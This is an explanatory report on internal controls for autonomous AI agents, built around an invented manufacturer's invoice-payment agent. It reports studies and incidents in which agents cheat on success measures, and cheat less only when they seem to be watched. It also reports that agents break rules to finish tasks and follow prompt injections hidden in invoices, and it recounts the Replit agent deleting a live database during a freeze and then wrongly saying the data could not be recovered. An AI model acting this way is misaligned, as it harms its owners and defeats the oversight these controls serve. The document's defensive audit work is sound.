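# Layered preventive and detective controls for autonomous AI agents: an internal-audit approach

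## Internal control and AI agents: the basic ideas

Internal control is the set of methods an organisation uses to keep its people and systems from making serious errors or abusing their powers. Examples include requiring a second signature on large payments and comparing the accounts with the bank statement each month. Managers design and run these controls, and internal and external auditors judge whether they work.

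An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions through tools. A chatbot answers a question about an overdue invoice with text, whereas an agent can open the accounting system, read the invoice and pay it. Most agents are built around a large language model, a program that works out each next step from its instructions and what it has read so far. An agent that can make payments, change files or run commands can make the mistakes that internal control is meant to contain. However, accountants developed their control methods for clerks and managers, and it is not obvious how many of those methods still work for AI agents.

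A hypothetical manufacturer uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The company receives 2,000 invoices a month, averaging $5,000 each, and so pays out $10 million a month. For each invoice, the agent looks up the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record, checks that all three agree, and instructs the bank to pay. Twenty of the 2,000 invoices are bad: duplicates, bills for goods that never arrived, or a real supplier's invoice with a fraudster's account number on it. If the agent paid all twenty, the company would lose $100,000 a month.

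### The COSO framework

The best-known description of internal control comes from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a private body that five American associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives fund. It first published its framework in 1992. The current edition, COSO's *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013), describes internal control as a process by which the board, managers and other staff obtain "reasonable assurance" that the organisation will meet its objectives in operations, reporting and compliance with the law. The process has five components, which COSO spells out in seventeen principles:

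- the control environment: standards of conduct, lines of authority, the way the organisation hires, rewards and holds people to account;
- risk assessment: working out what could keep the organisation from its objectives, fraud included;
- control activities: the approvals, checks and reconciliations themselves;
- information and communication: getting the facts that controls need to the people who run them;
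- monitoring activities: finding out, continuously or at intervals, whether the other components still work.

The framework predates AI agents, and COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* has since adapted it to generative models.

COSO uses the word "reasonable" deliberately. An effective system reduces the risk of missing an objective to an acceptable level, and management has to judge what is acceptable. If the manufacturer accepts one bad payment a month, its controls together need to stop nineteen of the twenty bad invoices. The one that gets through is its residual risk, the risk that remains after all controls have acted.

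### Types of control

Some of the terms below come from auditing. The distinction between soft and hard constraints matters mainly for AI agents.

| Term | Meaning | Example from paying invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive control | Acts before the harmful action takes effect | The payment system refuses an invoice number that it has already paid |
| Detective control | Finds a failure after the action has taken effect | Each morning an accountant compares yesterday's payments with the orders |
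| Corrective control | Stops, reverses or repairs a failure once someone has found it | The accountant suspends the agent and asks the bank to recall the transfer |
| Soft constraint | Holds only if the agent follows it | The agent's instructions tell it to pay approved suppliers only |
| Hard constraint | Software or people outside the model enforce it, whatever the agent decides | The bank rejects transfers to any account that is not on the approved list |
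| Compensating control | Limits the damage when another control is missing or weak | Nobody is free to approve payments, so the owner reviews a sample every week |
| Design effectiveness | Whether a control would meet its aim if it worked as intended | A block on unapproved payments above $10,000 cannot stop a fraud of $9,000 |
| Operating effectiveness | Whether a control in fact works as designed, over time | The block still works in the week after a software update |

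COSO distinguishes preventive from detective controls by timing, and adds that the critical part of both is what someone does about the result. A report of duplicate payments, for example, is no use as a control if nobody reads it. Under COSO's definition, a detective control has to find the problem after the first processing step but before the final objective, such as publishing the accounts, is met. A few weeks may be soon enough to find a wrong entry in the books, but the same afternoon may be too late to find a transfer to a fraudster. This is one reason to put preventive controls first when an action is hard to reverse. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) now also calls for US agencies to prioritize preventive controls.

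A common mistake in judging design effectiveness is to assume that a diligently performed control covers the whole risk. COSO gives the example of a purchasing manager who reviews every purchase above $1 million. The review limits the largest losses but does not cover purchases of $1 million or less, however diligently the manager does it. COSO tests whether the components of a control system are "present", meaning that they exist in its design and implementation, and "functioning", meaning that they continue to exist in its daily operation.

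Auditors have had little need to separate soft constraints from hard ones. *The Quaestor*, the newsletter of RIT's audit office, lists an authorised signature on a payment form, written policies and staff training all as preventive controls. For an agent, a written policy works very differently from a required approval. The policy is added to the agent's instructions as text, which the model may or may not follow on a given invoice, while a payment system can require approval regardless of what the model produces.

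COSO also observes that automated controls tend to be more reliable than manual ones because they involve less human judgement, provided that the organisation keeps the underlying technology under control. An automated match is reliable because it applies one fixed rule. The same reasoning does not cover the agent, even though it is also software, because the manufacturer uses it for invoices that call for judgement. The company does better to treat the agent as a worker whose output needs controls, and to look elsewhere for its automated controls.

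### What controls have never been able to do

COSO says that internal control "is not a panacea". People, including those who operate the controls, misjudge and make simple errors. An accountant who has compared 99 matching payments may approve the hundredth without checking it. Two people can collude, which defeats separation of duties, the practice of dividing a sensitive task so that no single party can both propose and approve it. Managers can override controls that they have the power to switch off. Outside events can prevent an organization from meeting an objective even when every control works, and no control can correct an objective that was wrong from the start.

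Controls also cost money. If a person spent ten minutes on each of the manufacturer's 2,000 invoices, the work would take 333 hours a month, roughly two full-time jobs. That may be worth paying for to avoid losses of $100,000. A second reader would cost as much again and would guard only against the few bad invoices that the first reader missed. COSO accepts that organisations weigh costs against benefits and notes that costs are usually easier to measure. It also says that cost alone is not an acceptable reason to go without internal control.

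### How controls act on the people under them

A control filters out some bad payments. When people make the payments, it also makes them more careful, because they know it is there. Wichita State University's *Your Role in Internal Control* (2023) advises supervisors in departments with too few staff to divide every task to compensate by reviewing work regularly and openly. It suggests that a team's knowledge that someone is looking may be the best preventive control of all. On this view, when clerks paid the invoices, the manufacturer's morning reconciliation both found bad payments and made the clerks careful the day before.

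Accounting researchers have studied this second effect. *The Effects of Preventive and Detective Controls on Employee Performance and Motivation* (Christ, Emett and colleagues, 2012) examined how the two types of control affect workers' performance and motivation, rather than how many errors each type catches. A later experiment shows that a control can change how people work without punishing them. *Compensation or feedback* (Christ, Emett and colleagues, 2016) found that employees can do better on a task with two aspects when the firm pays for one and gives feedback on the other than when it pays for both.

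Controls do not always affect behaviour the way their designer wants. In the field experiment *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students to identify euro coins and monitored only the quality of the work. Quality improved only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh. Punctuality, which nobody monitored, fell substantially whatever the penalties. Ten percent of the participants stole, with or without monitoring. This also illustrates how much employees differ in honesty, and a company that employs several clerks can count on most of them being honest at any one time.

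*The effects of different types of internal controls on self-control* (Allen, Heninger and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments in which 462 participants worked under preventive controls, detective controls with immediate feedback, or detective controls with delayed feedback. The type of control had no significant relation to self-control and no effect on ethical judgements. Together with the coin experiment, these results suggest that controls change people's behaviour through attention, feedback and the fear of a penalty, but do little to make people more honest.

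### Where the comparison with employees breaks down

An AI agent has no salary, licence or reputation to lose. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal analysis, finds that the penalties that discipline human agents, from fines to social stigma, are very difficult to apply to AI. It also does not recommend building agents that would care about such penalties. An agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with its owner, and one that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown.

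Experiments mostly support the doubt about deterrence. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports on a simulated society of AI agents in which institutions punished crimes. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. One agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. Its profile instructed it to create conflict, and in its written reasoning it treated each report against it as more conflict, where a person might have seen a setback. One agent with an unusual profile is weak evidence for a general rule, but a sanction may plausibly fail to change an agent's behaviour if it leaves the agent's instructions unchanged. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a similar result in a game where players choose how much to contribute. A punishment stage sustained contributions among the human players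 in the original study but slightly lowered them among simulated players.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found more mixed results when it tested whether models cheat on a task's measure of success. Three of the models cheated. A threat of shutdown made no difference to them (they cheated in 67% of episodes with the threat and 68% without it), while repeated failure and criticism raised the rate to 86%. A cue that someone was watching lowered the cheating rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 from 97% to 75%, but had no effect on two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, so the results are tentative. They are still evidence against the claim that no agent responds to supervision. However, they also undermine any plan that relies on this response, since only one of the three models showed it, and that model still cheated in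 three quarters of episodes.

*Guardrails Between Agents* concludes that even if an agent cannot be deterred, the organisation that runs it can be, because courts, contracts and liability still apply to that organisation. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that this will not be enough with billions of AI actors in the economy, and that the law will have to give agents themselves incentives. That first requires agents with stable identities and coherent goals, to which a court could attribute an act. The manufacturer has no such agent today, but its finance director can be made to answer for the payments its current agent makes, as COSO's control environment expects.

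Copies of one model raise a different problem because they tend to make the same mistakes. Three clerks bring different experience to an ambiguous invoice, so one may notice what another misreads, but three copies of one model mostly lack that variety. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models estimate quantities and compared their errors on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern. Errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.73 to 0.91, and errors from different models at 0.37 to 0.60. Asking the same model again averages out the part of the error that changes between answers, which was close to random, but does not remove the part the answers share. Estimating quantities is different from processing invoices, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same tendency across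 hundreds of models on standard tests. When two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and this happens more often with more accurate models.

This makes a second reviewer less effective at catching errors. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) works through a case much like the manufacturer's, in which one agent matches invoices to orders and a second agent from the same model family repeats the matching as an audit. It rates that audit no higher than the first agent's own word. The rating rests on an argument about the set-up rather than a trial, though the correlations above are consistent with it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that agents can also approve one another's requests. A rule against approving one's own request does not cover this.

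The faster a worker processes payments, the more money an error can misdirect before anyone catches it. A clerk who spends ten minutes on each $5,000 invoice and starts misreading account numbers at nine o'clock will have sent out six payments, totaling $30,000, by ten. An agent making the same error can process all 100 of the day's invoices in that hour, sending out $500,000 before the morning reconciliation.

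Agents also vary from run to run. In the cheating experiment, DeepSeek cheated in 67% of episodes without the watching cue. Some of that variation may reflect different pressure in different episodes, but one clean run is still weak evidence about the next. A year of honest work is some evidence of an employee's character, whereas handling one tricky invoice correctly shows that an agent can do it but not how often it will.

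### Where agents are easier to control than staff

An auditor can at least measure how much an agent's behaviour varies by repeating the same test. Suppose the agent pays a certain kind of fraudulent invoice one time in a hundred. An auditor who tries it 20 times has an 82% chance (0.99 to the power of 20) of seeing no failure. After 300 trials, that chance falls to 5%. The test would not work on a clerk, who would recognise the invoice the second time. An agent that starts each trial afresh has no memory of the last one, and the company can repeat the whole series whenever it changes the model. The calculation assumes that the test invoices resemble the ones that fraudsters will send.

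AI agents can also leave better records than a clerk, whose reasons for paying an invoice are mostly in the clerk's head. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) proposes a system for payment agents that keeps evidence from before and after each payment. The earlier evidence covers who gave the mandate, where the data came from, which version of the policy applied, and what limits and approvals were in force. An auditor can then replay the control decisions exactly instead of interviewing people about them. According to the paper, such a record cannot show that nothing happened outside the system, that the statements in it are true, or that the policy was legitimate. Someone independent still has to test whether the record is complete.

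The strongest point in favour of the analogy is that an agent can be confined more tightly than a clerk. A clerk can telephone the bank, borrow a colleague's password or walk into the warehouse, but an agent can reach only what its tools and access rights allow, and software can check each attempt. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six models with and without such enforcement. With enforcement, information leaks fell in all six models under neutral instructions, by between 6 and 31 percentage points, even though the models did not detectably attempt fewer unsafe actions. With about 252 runs in each group, however, the test could have missed an effect on attempts smaller than 10 to 13 points.

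For the manufacturer, the morning reconciliation therefore does much less to make anyone careful and is useful mainly for finding money that has already gone. A check that runs before the transfer remains almost as effective, because it never depended on the clerk's fear of being caught.

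## Listing what the agent can do and what could go wrong

A company has to decide which of an agent's actions, such as payments, need a check beforehand and what each check should test for. Internal auditors work this out with a risk and control matrix, a table that matches each thing that could go wrong with a control. The accounts payable example in the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Engagement Planning* (2017) has five columns: business objective, risk, impact, likelihood and control. Auditors can add columns for whether a control is preventive or detective, whether a person or software performs it, and how often it runs. For an AI agent, it helps to start one step earlier by listing the actions the agent can take.

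Suppose the manufacturer, an invented company with invented figures, has switched to smaller, more frequent orders. Its agent now pays 10,000 invoices a month, averaging $1,000, so the monthly total is still $10 million. Without controls, 100 of these payments would be wrong. Sixty would be ordinary mistakes, 25 would break a company rule, and 15 would use bank details that a fraudster had changed. If these 100 payments are of average size, they total $100,000 a month.

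### Listing the actions

*For AI Developers*, from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, advises developers to list the functions a system performs and compare them with a standard list of capabilities. This shows what the agent is for. The company also needs to know what the agent could do by mistake or under an outsider's influence. Access rights are a better guide to that because they cover every tool the agent can call and everything it may do with each one.

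GovTech's standard list of 13 capabilities is part of its Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) describe in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*. The list includes planning, business transactions, official communication and running code. Khoo and colleagues chose capabilities over tools because several tools may do the same thing and one tool may do many things. For example, a single connector to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, can let an agent both read proposed changes and add its own code. Rules written for each tool would also go out of date quickly.

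That makes sense for a central team that oversees dozens of different agents, but "business transactions" is too broad for one agent's matrix, because paying an invoice and changing where the money goes need different controls. The manufacturer can use the 13 capabilities to check for gaps and then list individual actions. If several agents work together, it should list what they can do as a group. GovTech counts a capability as belonging to the whole system even when only one agent has it.

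Suppose the IT department gave the agent the same permissions as the clerk it replaced. The clerk could edit supplier records, so the agent can too, although its job never requires this. A list based on the agent's job would contain only the first four actions below.

| Action | Size of the harm | Speed | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices, orders and delivery records | No direct loss, but prices and account numbers could leak | Thousands of records in minutes | Nobody can take back leaked information |
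| Pay an invoice | $1,000 on average | About 500 payments each working day | Difficult once the recipient has moved the money |
| Mark an invoice as paid | A supplier goes unpaid and the accounts are wrong | About 500 entries each working day | Easy, with a correcting entry |
| Email a supplier | A promise or disclosure that the company did not intend | Seconds | The company can correct an email but not unsend it |
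| Change a supplier's bank details | Every later payment to that supplier | From the next payment onwards | The record is easy to restore, the money is not |

Some agents operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard instead of having a short list of tools. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) points out that these agents can do anything a person could do on that computer. The company therefore has to list everything the logged-in account can reach, which may be a good reason not to use such an agent for payments.

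### Rating size, speed and reversibility

IMDA separates what makes a failure more severe from what makes it more likely. Severity depends on whether the agent can change data or only read it, whether anyone can reverse the change, and how much error the business can tolerate. Failures become more likely when the agent plans its own steps, when the task is complicated, and when the agent reads material from outside the company.

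In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, a business software firm, used such ratings to decide how much its IT support agent could do alone. It scored each type of request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review every step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

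Dayos classes the first group as fully reversible. That is true of the password itself, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, nobody can undo what the impostor reads before the next audit. A company should therefore rate how reversible both the action and its consequences are. The supplier's bank details in the table take a minute to restore, but restoring them doesn't recover money already sent.

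*Engagement Planning* lists speed as an optional measure, alongside impact and likelihood. For an agent, it should be standard, because one error can affect a whole day's payments before the morning reconciliation.

Auditors often plot impact against likelihood on a heat map, a coloured grid. The Institute of Internal Auditors warns that this makes the two look equally important, when a rare, high-impact risk usually deserves priority over a frequent, low-impact one. The GovTech framework by Khoo and colleagues can produce the opposite result. It scores both measures from 1 to 5 and asks each company to set a minimum for each. In the worked example of a web research agent, the minimums are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. They cut 38 applicable risks to ten, which require 17 controls, but would also exclude a risk that scored 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood. The manufacturer should keep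 every risk with the highest impact score, such as a single enormous payment, however unlikely it seems.

The ratings should describe inherent risk, meaning the risk before any control has acted. Auditors assess it by asking what could go wrong if there were no controls. It is easy to let an existing control lower the rating by mistake. In the web research example, Khoo and colleagues give a badly aligned model an impact score of only 2, partly because a person checks the agent's output. That score means the risk needs no further controls, but the person's check is itself a control. If people later stop checking, the matrix will not show that the risk has grown.

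### Sorting failures by cause

Two payments can look equally wrong in the accounts and still need different controls, because they went wrong for different reasons. Six causes cover most of what can happen to the manufacturer:

- Ordinary mistakes: the agent follows the rules but gets a fact wrong. It may read $1,800 as $18,000 or fail to notice a duplicate.
- Rules forgotten or misread: the agent loses track of an instruction or misunderstands it. It might take a $10,000 approval limit to apply to each instalment instead of the whole invoice.
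- Rules broken to finish a task: the agent has the rule available but acts against it because the rule is in the way. A delivery record is missing, the agent's goal is to clear the queue, and it pays anyway.
- Instructions planted by outsiders: someone hides text in an invoice or email, and the model treats it as an order from the company. Security specialists call this prompt injection.
- False input data: the document contains no hidden orders, but something in it is untrue, such as the account number.
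- Excessive permissions: the agent can do something that its job does not require, such as editing supplier records.

Khoo and colleagues use three broader categories, for failures of the agent itself, manipulation from outside, and faults in tools or other resources. These are useful for a first pass, but "agent failure" covers both an agent that misread a rule and one that deliberately broke it to finish the job. Clearer wording may reduce misreading but do little to prevent deliberate breaches. IMDA comes closer to this distinction by separating erroneous from unauthorised actions, although a misread rule can lead to either.

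Planted instructions and false data also need separate controls, even when the same fraudster uses both. A filter that searches invoices for hidden commands will let a false account number through, because an account number is not a command. An agent that follows its owner's instructions perfectly would still send the payment to that account.

Excessive permissions increase the damage that the other five causes can do, though they rarely cause a bad payment on their own. An agent that misreads an email about new bank details may pay one invoice to the wrong account. If it can also edit the supplier's record, it may send every later payment to that supplier there too.

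Sometimes nobody can tell the causes apart. When the agent pays an invoice without a delivery record, the payment log looks the same whether the agent forgot the rule or ignored it. The manufacturer does not need to know which happened if the payment system refuses any invoice without a delivery record, because this hard constraint blocks the payment in both cases.

### Matching each failure to a control

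The manufacturer can now fill in its matrix. The controls are examples that would fit each row, and none has yet stopped a problem.

| Failure | Bad payments a month | Cause | Control before payment | Control after payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays the wrong amount or pays twice | 60 | Ordinary mistakes | Software compares the amount with the order and refuses invoice numbers already paid | An accountant reconciles payments with orders each morning |
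| The agent pays without a required approval or delivery record | 25 | Rules forgotten, misread or broken to finish the task | The payment system refuses invoices that lack either one | A daily report lists payments with missing documents |
| The agent pays a real supplier's invoice into a fraudster's account | 15 | False input data or planted instructions | An employee telephones the supplier before the company uses a new account | The company asks suppliers to confirm what they have received |
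| The agent changes a supplier's bank details | None in a normal month | Excessive permissions, combined with any other cause | IT removes the permission | A daily report lists every change to supplier records |

A good way to test whether a control matches a risk is to trace one bad payment through the control and check what information it uses. For example, when a fraudster has changed a real supplier's bank details, the goods have arrived, the price is right, and the invoice, order and delivery record all agree. Comparing those documents would therefore pass all 15 frauds, even if the comparison worked perfectly. Catching them requires information from outside the documents, so an employee telephones the supplier on a number the company had before the change.

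A row with fewer bad payments can matter more, because less of the money may be recovered. If suppliers returned 90% of the money they received by mistake and none of the money lost to fraud came back, the 60 mistakes would cost $6,000 a month and the 15 frauds would cost $15,000.

Each row also needs a corrective control, though rows can share the same one. Someone must have the authority to suspend the agent, ask the bank to recall payments and restore altered records. For some rows, it may be best to remove the agent's ability to take the action.

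### COSO's guidance on generative AI

COSO released its guidance, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI*, in February 2026. It recommends a similar sequence: list the uses of AI, assess the risks of each, then match preventive, detective and corrective controls to the significant ones. COSO sorts the uses into eight capability types:

1. data extraction and ingestion
2. data transformation and integration
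3. automated transaction processing and reconciliation
4. workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution
5. judgment, forecasting and insight generation
6. AI-powered monitoring and continuous review
7. knowledge retrieval and summarization
8. human–AI collaboration

The invoice agent does the first four. It reads each invoice, puts the details into a standard form, matches them to the order and carries the job through to payment.

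COSO also names five characteristics of generative AI that should shape the controls. Its outputs are probabilistic and can be wrong even when they sound confident, so people should treat them as claims to check. It is dynamic, because models, prompts and data keep changing. It scales easily, which also multiplies its errors. It has a low barrier to entry, so staff may start using it without approval. It can also help govern other generative AI, for instance by having several independent models check one another's answers. This last point is the most doubtful, because different models often make the same mistakes.

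Appendix B of the guidance gives a profile for each type. The one for agents appears there as "Workflow orchestration and dynamic process management". Its controls follow the five components of COSO's framework:

- control environment: put a named person in charge of each AI-driven workflow, and define who must approve changes to it;
- risk assessment: test how the agent routes work in unusual cases, and look for conflicts with separation of duties;
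- control activities: simulate routing changes before they go live, require several people to approve configuration changes, and show users why the agent routed an item as it did;
- information and communication: tell the people affected when the routing logic changes, and give them a way to dispute a decision;
- monitoring: audit where the work went, and analyse how often people overrode the agent or escalated a case.

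COSO promises "minimum control expectations" in its summary but describes the examples in the appendix as illustrative and not exhaustive. In *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, the accounting firm Deloitte advises companies to treat the guidance as an addition to the 2013 framework, not as a rulebook.

Used alone, the agent profile would do little to protect the manufacturer. Most of its controls concern who may change the workflow and whether work reaches the right person, and none would directly stop any of the 100 bad payments. The profile for transaction processing is more useful. It calls for automatic posting only above a tested confidence threshold, a queue for exceptions, and people who periodically redo the reconciliation by hand. The profile for data extraction lists manipulated inputs as a risk and recommends that a person review any field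 the system reads with low confidence. A false account number in a clean, typed invoice would not trigger that review, because the system would read it correctly and with high confidence. An anomaly alert, which the profile also recommends, could catch it if the alert were set to flag new account numbers.

COSO deliberately leaves out established guidance on ordinary IT controls, such as those for network security, changes to non-AI software, and separation of duties in ERP systems (the software in which a company keeps its orders, accounts and supplier records), but says these controls remain necessary. The manufacturer's 15 frauds show how much depends on having them in place. A company that follows all the AI guidance could still let one clerk both enter and approve a supplier's new bank account. A fraudster would then have to fool only that clerk, and the agent would pay a record that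 looks entirely genuine.

### How the matrix goes wrong

The most damaging error is leaving an action off the list, because nobody looks for a control over something they do not know the agent can do. Some actions are missed at the start, such as editing supplier records through the inherited permission, and others become possible only later. *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services*, by the Responsible AI Institute, describes how companies relaxed confirmation requirements because a system was reliable, raised its limits because the business case was clear, and connected it to new software for a new use. Each change was reasonable, but together they gave a cautious pilot the powers of a high-risk system without anyone deciding that it should have them.

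COSO recommends updating the list of risks whenever a model or configuration changes, instead of once a year. The manufacturer could refuse to grant the agent any new permission until someone has added a row for it. Even careful authors find it hard to keep such lists consistent. For example, Khoo and colleagues count 48 applicable risks for an agent that writes software, but the register they draw from contains only 46.

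A list of single actions can also miss dangerous combinations. An agent that can only read email is fairly safe, and so is one that edits supplier records but sees only data from trusted staff. An agent that both reads email and edits supplier records can copy details from a fraudster's email into the payment file. IMDA recommends tracing how untrusted data can move through the whole system, which would reveal this path.

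Some controls may also match no failure. The manufacturer might count an offensive-language filter, left over from a customer service chatbot, among the payment agent's safeguards, though it would stop none of the 100 bad payments. In *Controls for agentic systems*, GovTech Singapore asks companies to link every control to at least one risk. It does not require a control for every risk, since some risks have no known effective control. For those risks, leaving the control cell empty is better than filling it with something that merely sounds relevant, because managers then have to decide whether they can accept the risk.

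The opposite error is to count one control against every risk. GovTech allows a control to address several risks, and Khoo and colleagues' published register lists human approval of high-impact actions against five, from untrustworthy models to badly made plans. That is reasonable as long as nobody counts the approval as five separate safeguards.

Suppose the manufacturer writes "an accountant approves every payment" in all four rows. At ten minutes each, 10,000 approvals would take 1,667 hours a month, or about ten full-time jobs. At one minute each, they would take about one full-time job, but the accountant would have little time to check anything beyond what the agent shows. The false account number would look as normal to the accountant as it did to the agent, and the approval would not cover a change to a supplier's record, because that is not a payment. A rushed accountant would weaken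 the controls in three rows at once. The manufacturer should enter the approval only where it could catch the failure, mark the rows that depend on the same person, and add a control to each that works without that person.

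## Limiting the agent by instructions and training

The simplest way to keep the invoice agent from paying without a delivery record is to tell it not to. The manufacturer can write the rule into the system prompt, a block of text that the model receives at the start of every task, or into a policy that the agent opens and reads. It can also rely on habits that the model's developer instilled through training, such as refusing to help with fraud. These are all soft constraints, which make the right action more likely, but if the model issues the order to pay anyway, the payment tool will carry it out.

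### How instructions and training are supposed to work

A language model produces its output in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token depends on all the text in the model's context. For the invoice agent, that text includes the system prompt, any policy it has opened, the invoice and its own earlier steps. Developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than the rest, but the effect of a rule in that prompt on a given payment still depends on what else the model has read.

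Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make good conduct more likely. The developer shows the model many examples of such conduct, or scores its attempts and reinforces the better ones. Trained habits apply in every task, and the customer does not have to write them down. However, the developer chooses these habits for all its customers at once. No developer has trained a model on the manufacturer's $10,000 approval limit, so for a rule like that, the company depends on the model's general habit of following instructions.

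### Why auditors would treat a written policy as weak

COSO's 2013 framework pairs policies, which set out what the organisation expects, with procedures that put them into action. A policy without a procedure leaves readers to decide how to carry it out. When the readers are clerks, supervision and the prospect of dismissal partly compensate for the missing procedure, but neither has a reliable effect on an agent, so the organisation has to rely almost entirely on the written text to guide it.

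An auditor would find problems with both design and operating effectiveness. The instruction "never pay without a delivery record" cannot stop a payment if the model misreads or ignores it, and those are the failures it is meant to prevent. The auditor also needs evidence that the control worked throughout the period. A month without breaches might mean that the agent followed the rule, or that every invoice had a delivery record. If the payment system enforces the same rule, the auditor can submit an invoice without a record, check that the system refuses it, and look up earlier refusals in the log.

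In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit reportedly violated a limit set mainly by instructions. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing the agent and had declared a "code and action freeze" to rule out changes to live systems. Fortune (2025), drawing largely on Lemkin's own posts, reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite instructions not to proceed without human approval. SFist (2025) quotes another instruction it disregarded, to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

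The agent could still change live data during the freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which is a hard constraint. He also announced better recovery tools and a planning-only mode for the agent.

The agent had told Lemkin that he could not recover the data, but he recovered it himself. Its explanation that it had "panicked" may also be unreliable, because a model generates accounts of its own conduct the same way it generates any other text. The published reports do not show whether the agent lost track of the freeze or disregarded it.

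### Prohibitions that fade

An instruction can lose its effect during a long task. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested 12 models in 4,416 simulated conversations about a fault in a web application. At the second turn (a turn is one message and the model's reply), the model read a policy file with three requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, Gamage asked for a detailed summary of the incident and used software to check which rules the model followed.

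Mistral Large 3 included the incident number in every summary, however long the conversation. It followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of summaries at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25.

The fading is less general than the paper's title suggests. Gamage has per-rule results for only four of the models. Compliance with the bullet-point ban fell from 60% to 10% in Qwen 3.5, varied between 43% and 77% in Nemotron, and stayed at 100% in Gemma 4. Compliance with the other four prohibitions stayed at 87% or above, except that Mistral's compliance with a ban on code blocks fell to 53%. Some requirements failed too. At every length, Qwen ended fewer than half of its summaries with a tag the policy required.

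Gamage favors the explanation that the model pays less attention to the policy as more text follows it. Another possibility is that models copy their own earlier replies. A reply that includes an incident number gives the model an example to repeat, but a reply that omits bullet points does not, and a single reply that uses them by mistake gives it a bad example. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

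The amount of text predicted failures better than the number of turns did. When Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools (roughly 10,000 tokens), Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point ban at turn 5 dropped from 73% to 50%. Connecting the invoice agent to more software could therefore make it less likely to follow its existing rules, even if nobody edits them.

All eight rules concerned formatting, and Gamage chose them because safety training does not reinforce them. Models might follow a ban on unapproved payments more reliably, since it is closer to what developers train them to respect, but the experiment did not test one. Gamage proposes restating prohibitions before models stop following them, or limiting the length of a conversation, but does not report testing either. The manufacturer can easily limit the length by starting a new conversation for each invoice.

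The experiment also gives auditors reason to doubt that an agent that follows one instruction is following the others. At turn 13, Mistral included the incident number in every reply but used forbidden bullet points in 63% of them. Similarly, if the manufacturer tells its agent to write "policy checked" beside each payment, the note could appear even beside payments that break the policy.

### Many rules at once

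Even in a single short task, an agent has to follow many rules at once. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 tasks that required software tools and imposed an average of seven types of constraint each. Some constraints limited the number of tool calls. Others set the order of steps, such as getting authorisation before opening certain data, or specified what the final answer had to contain. A program checked every step and alerted the model to any violation.

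All nine models broke constraints in more than half of the test instances, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 87%. GPT-5.2 had the highest rate of finishing tasks without breaking a constraint, at 18%.

These figures are much worse than the failure rate for any single rule would be. If an agent followed each of seven rules 90% of the time, and its lapses were independent, it would follow all seven in only 48% of tasks (0.9⁷). If it followed each rule 99% of the time, it would follow all seven in 93% of tasks. Developers have released stronger models since this test, but the same arithmetic applies to any model that is less than perfect. This is a reason to keep the manufacturer's instructions short and to remove any rule that software already enforces.

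Models were especially bad at keeping to limits on the number of tool calls. Ye and colleagues suspect that training causes this by rewarding a model for eventually completing a task, however many attempts it takes. After the checking program described their errors, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its errors and OpenAI's o3 corrected 19%. The invoice agent would need such feedback before the bank sends the money.

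### When a rule gets in the way of a target

The formatting rules in Gamage's experiment did not stop the model from doing its job. Rules about money often do. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, placed eight models in simulated economies, where they managed investments, quoted market prices, advised clients, set wages and priced services on a platform. The models acted through tools, so in most of the 828 cases software could judge what they did. Overall, between 8.5% and 40.6% of their actions broke a rule. The rates differed widely by type of rule, as these four models show:

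| Model | Numeric limits | Deception | Discrimination | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 2.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 14.3% | 1.0% | 33.0% |
| o3-mini | 28.7% | 28.1% | 39.3% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.6% | 22.9% | 57.0% | 35.4% |

Of the eight models, GLM-5 had the lowest violation rate overall but the highest on privacy. A good result on one type of rule is therefore poor evidence of how a model will do on another. If the manufacturer tests whether its agent respects payment limits, it still needs to test separately whether the agent leaks suppliers' prices.

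Ling and colleagues also varied the source of pressure to break a rule. In some cases the agent had only a performance goal, in others the user asked for a breach, and in the rest a third party, such as a manager or client, pushed for one. The effect depended on the rule. One rule capped how much of a fund the agent could put into one risky asset. No model broke this cap when the user asked it to, but two models broke it in 92% and 94% of cases when they had only a performance goal.

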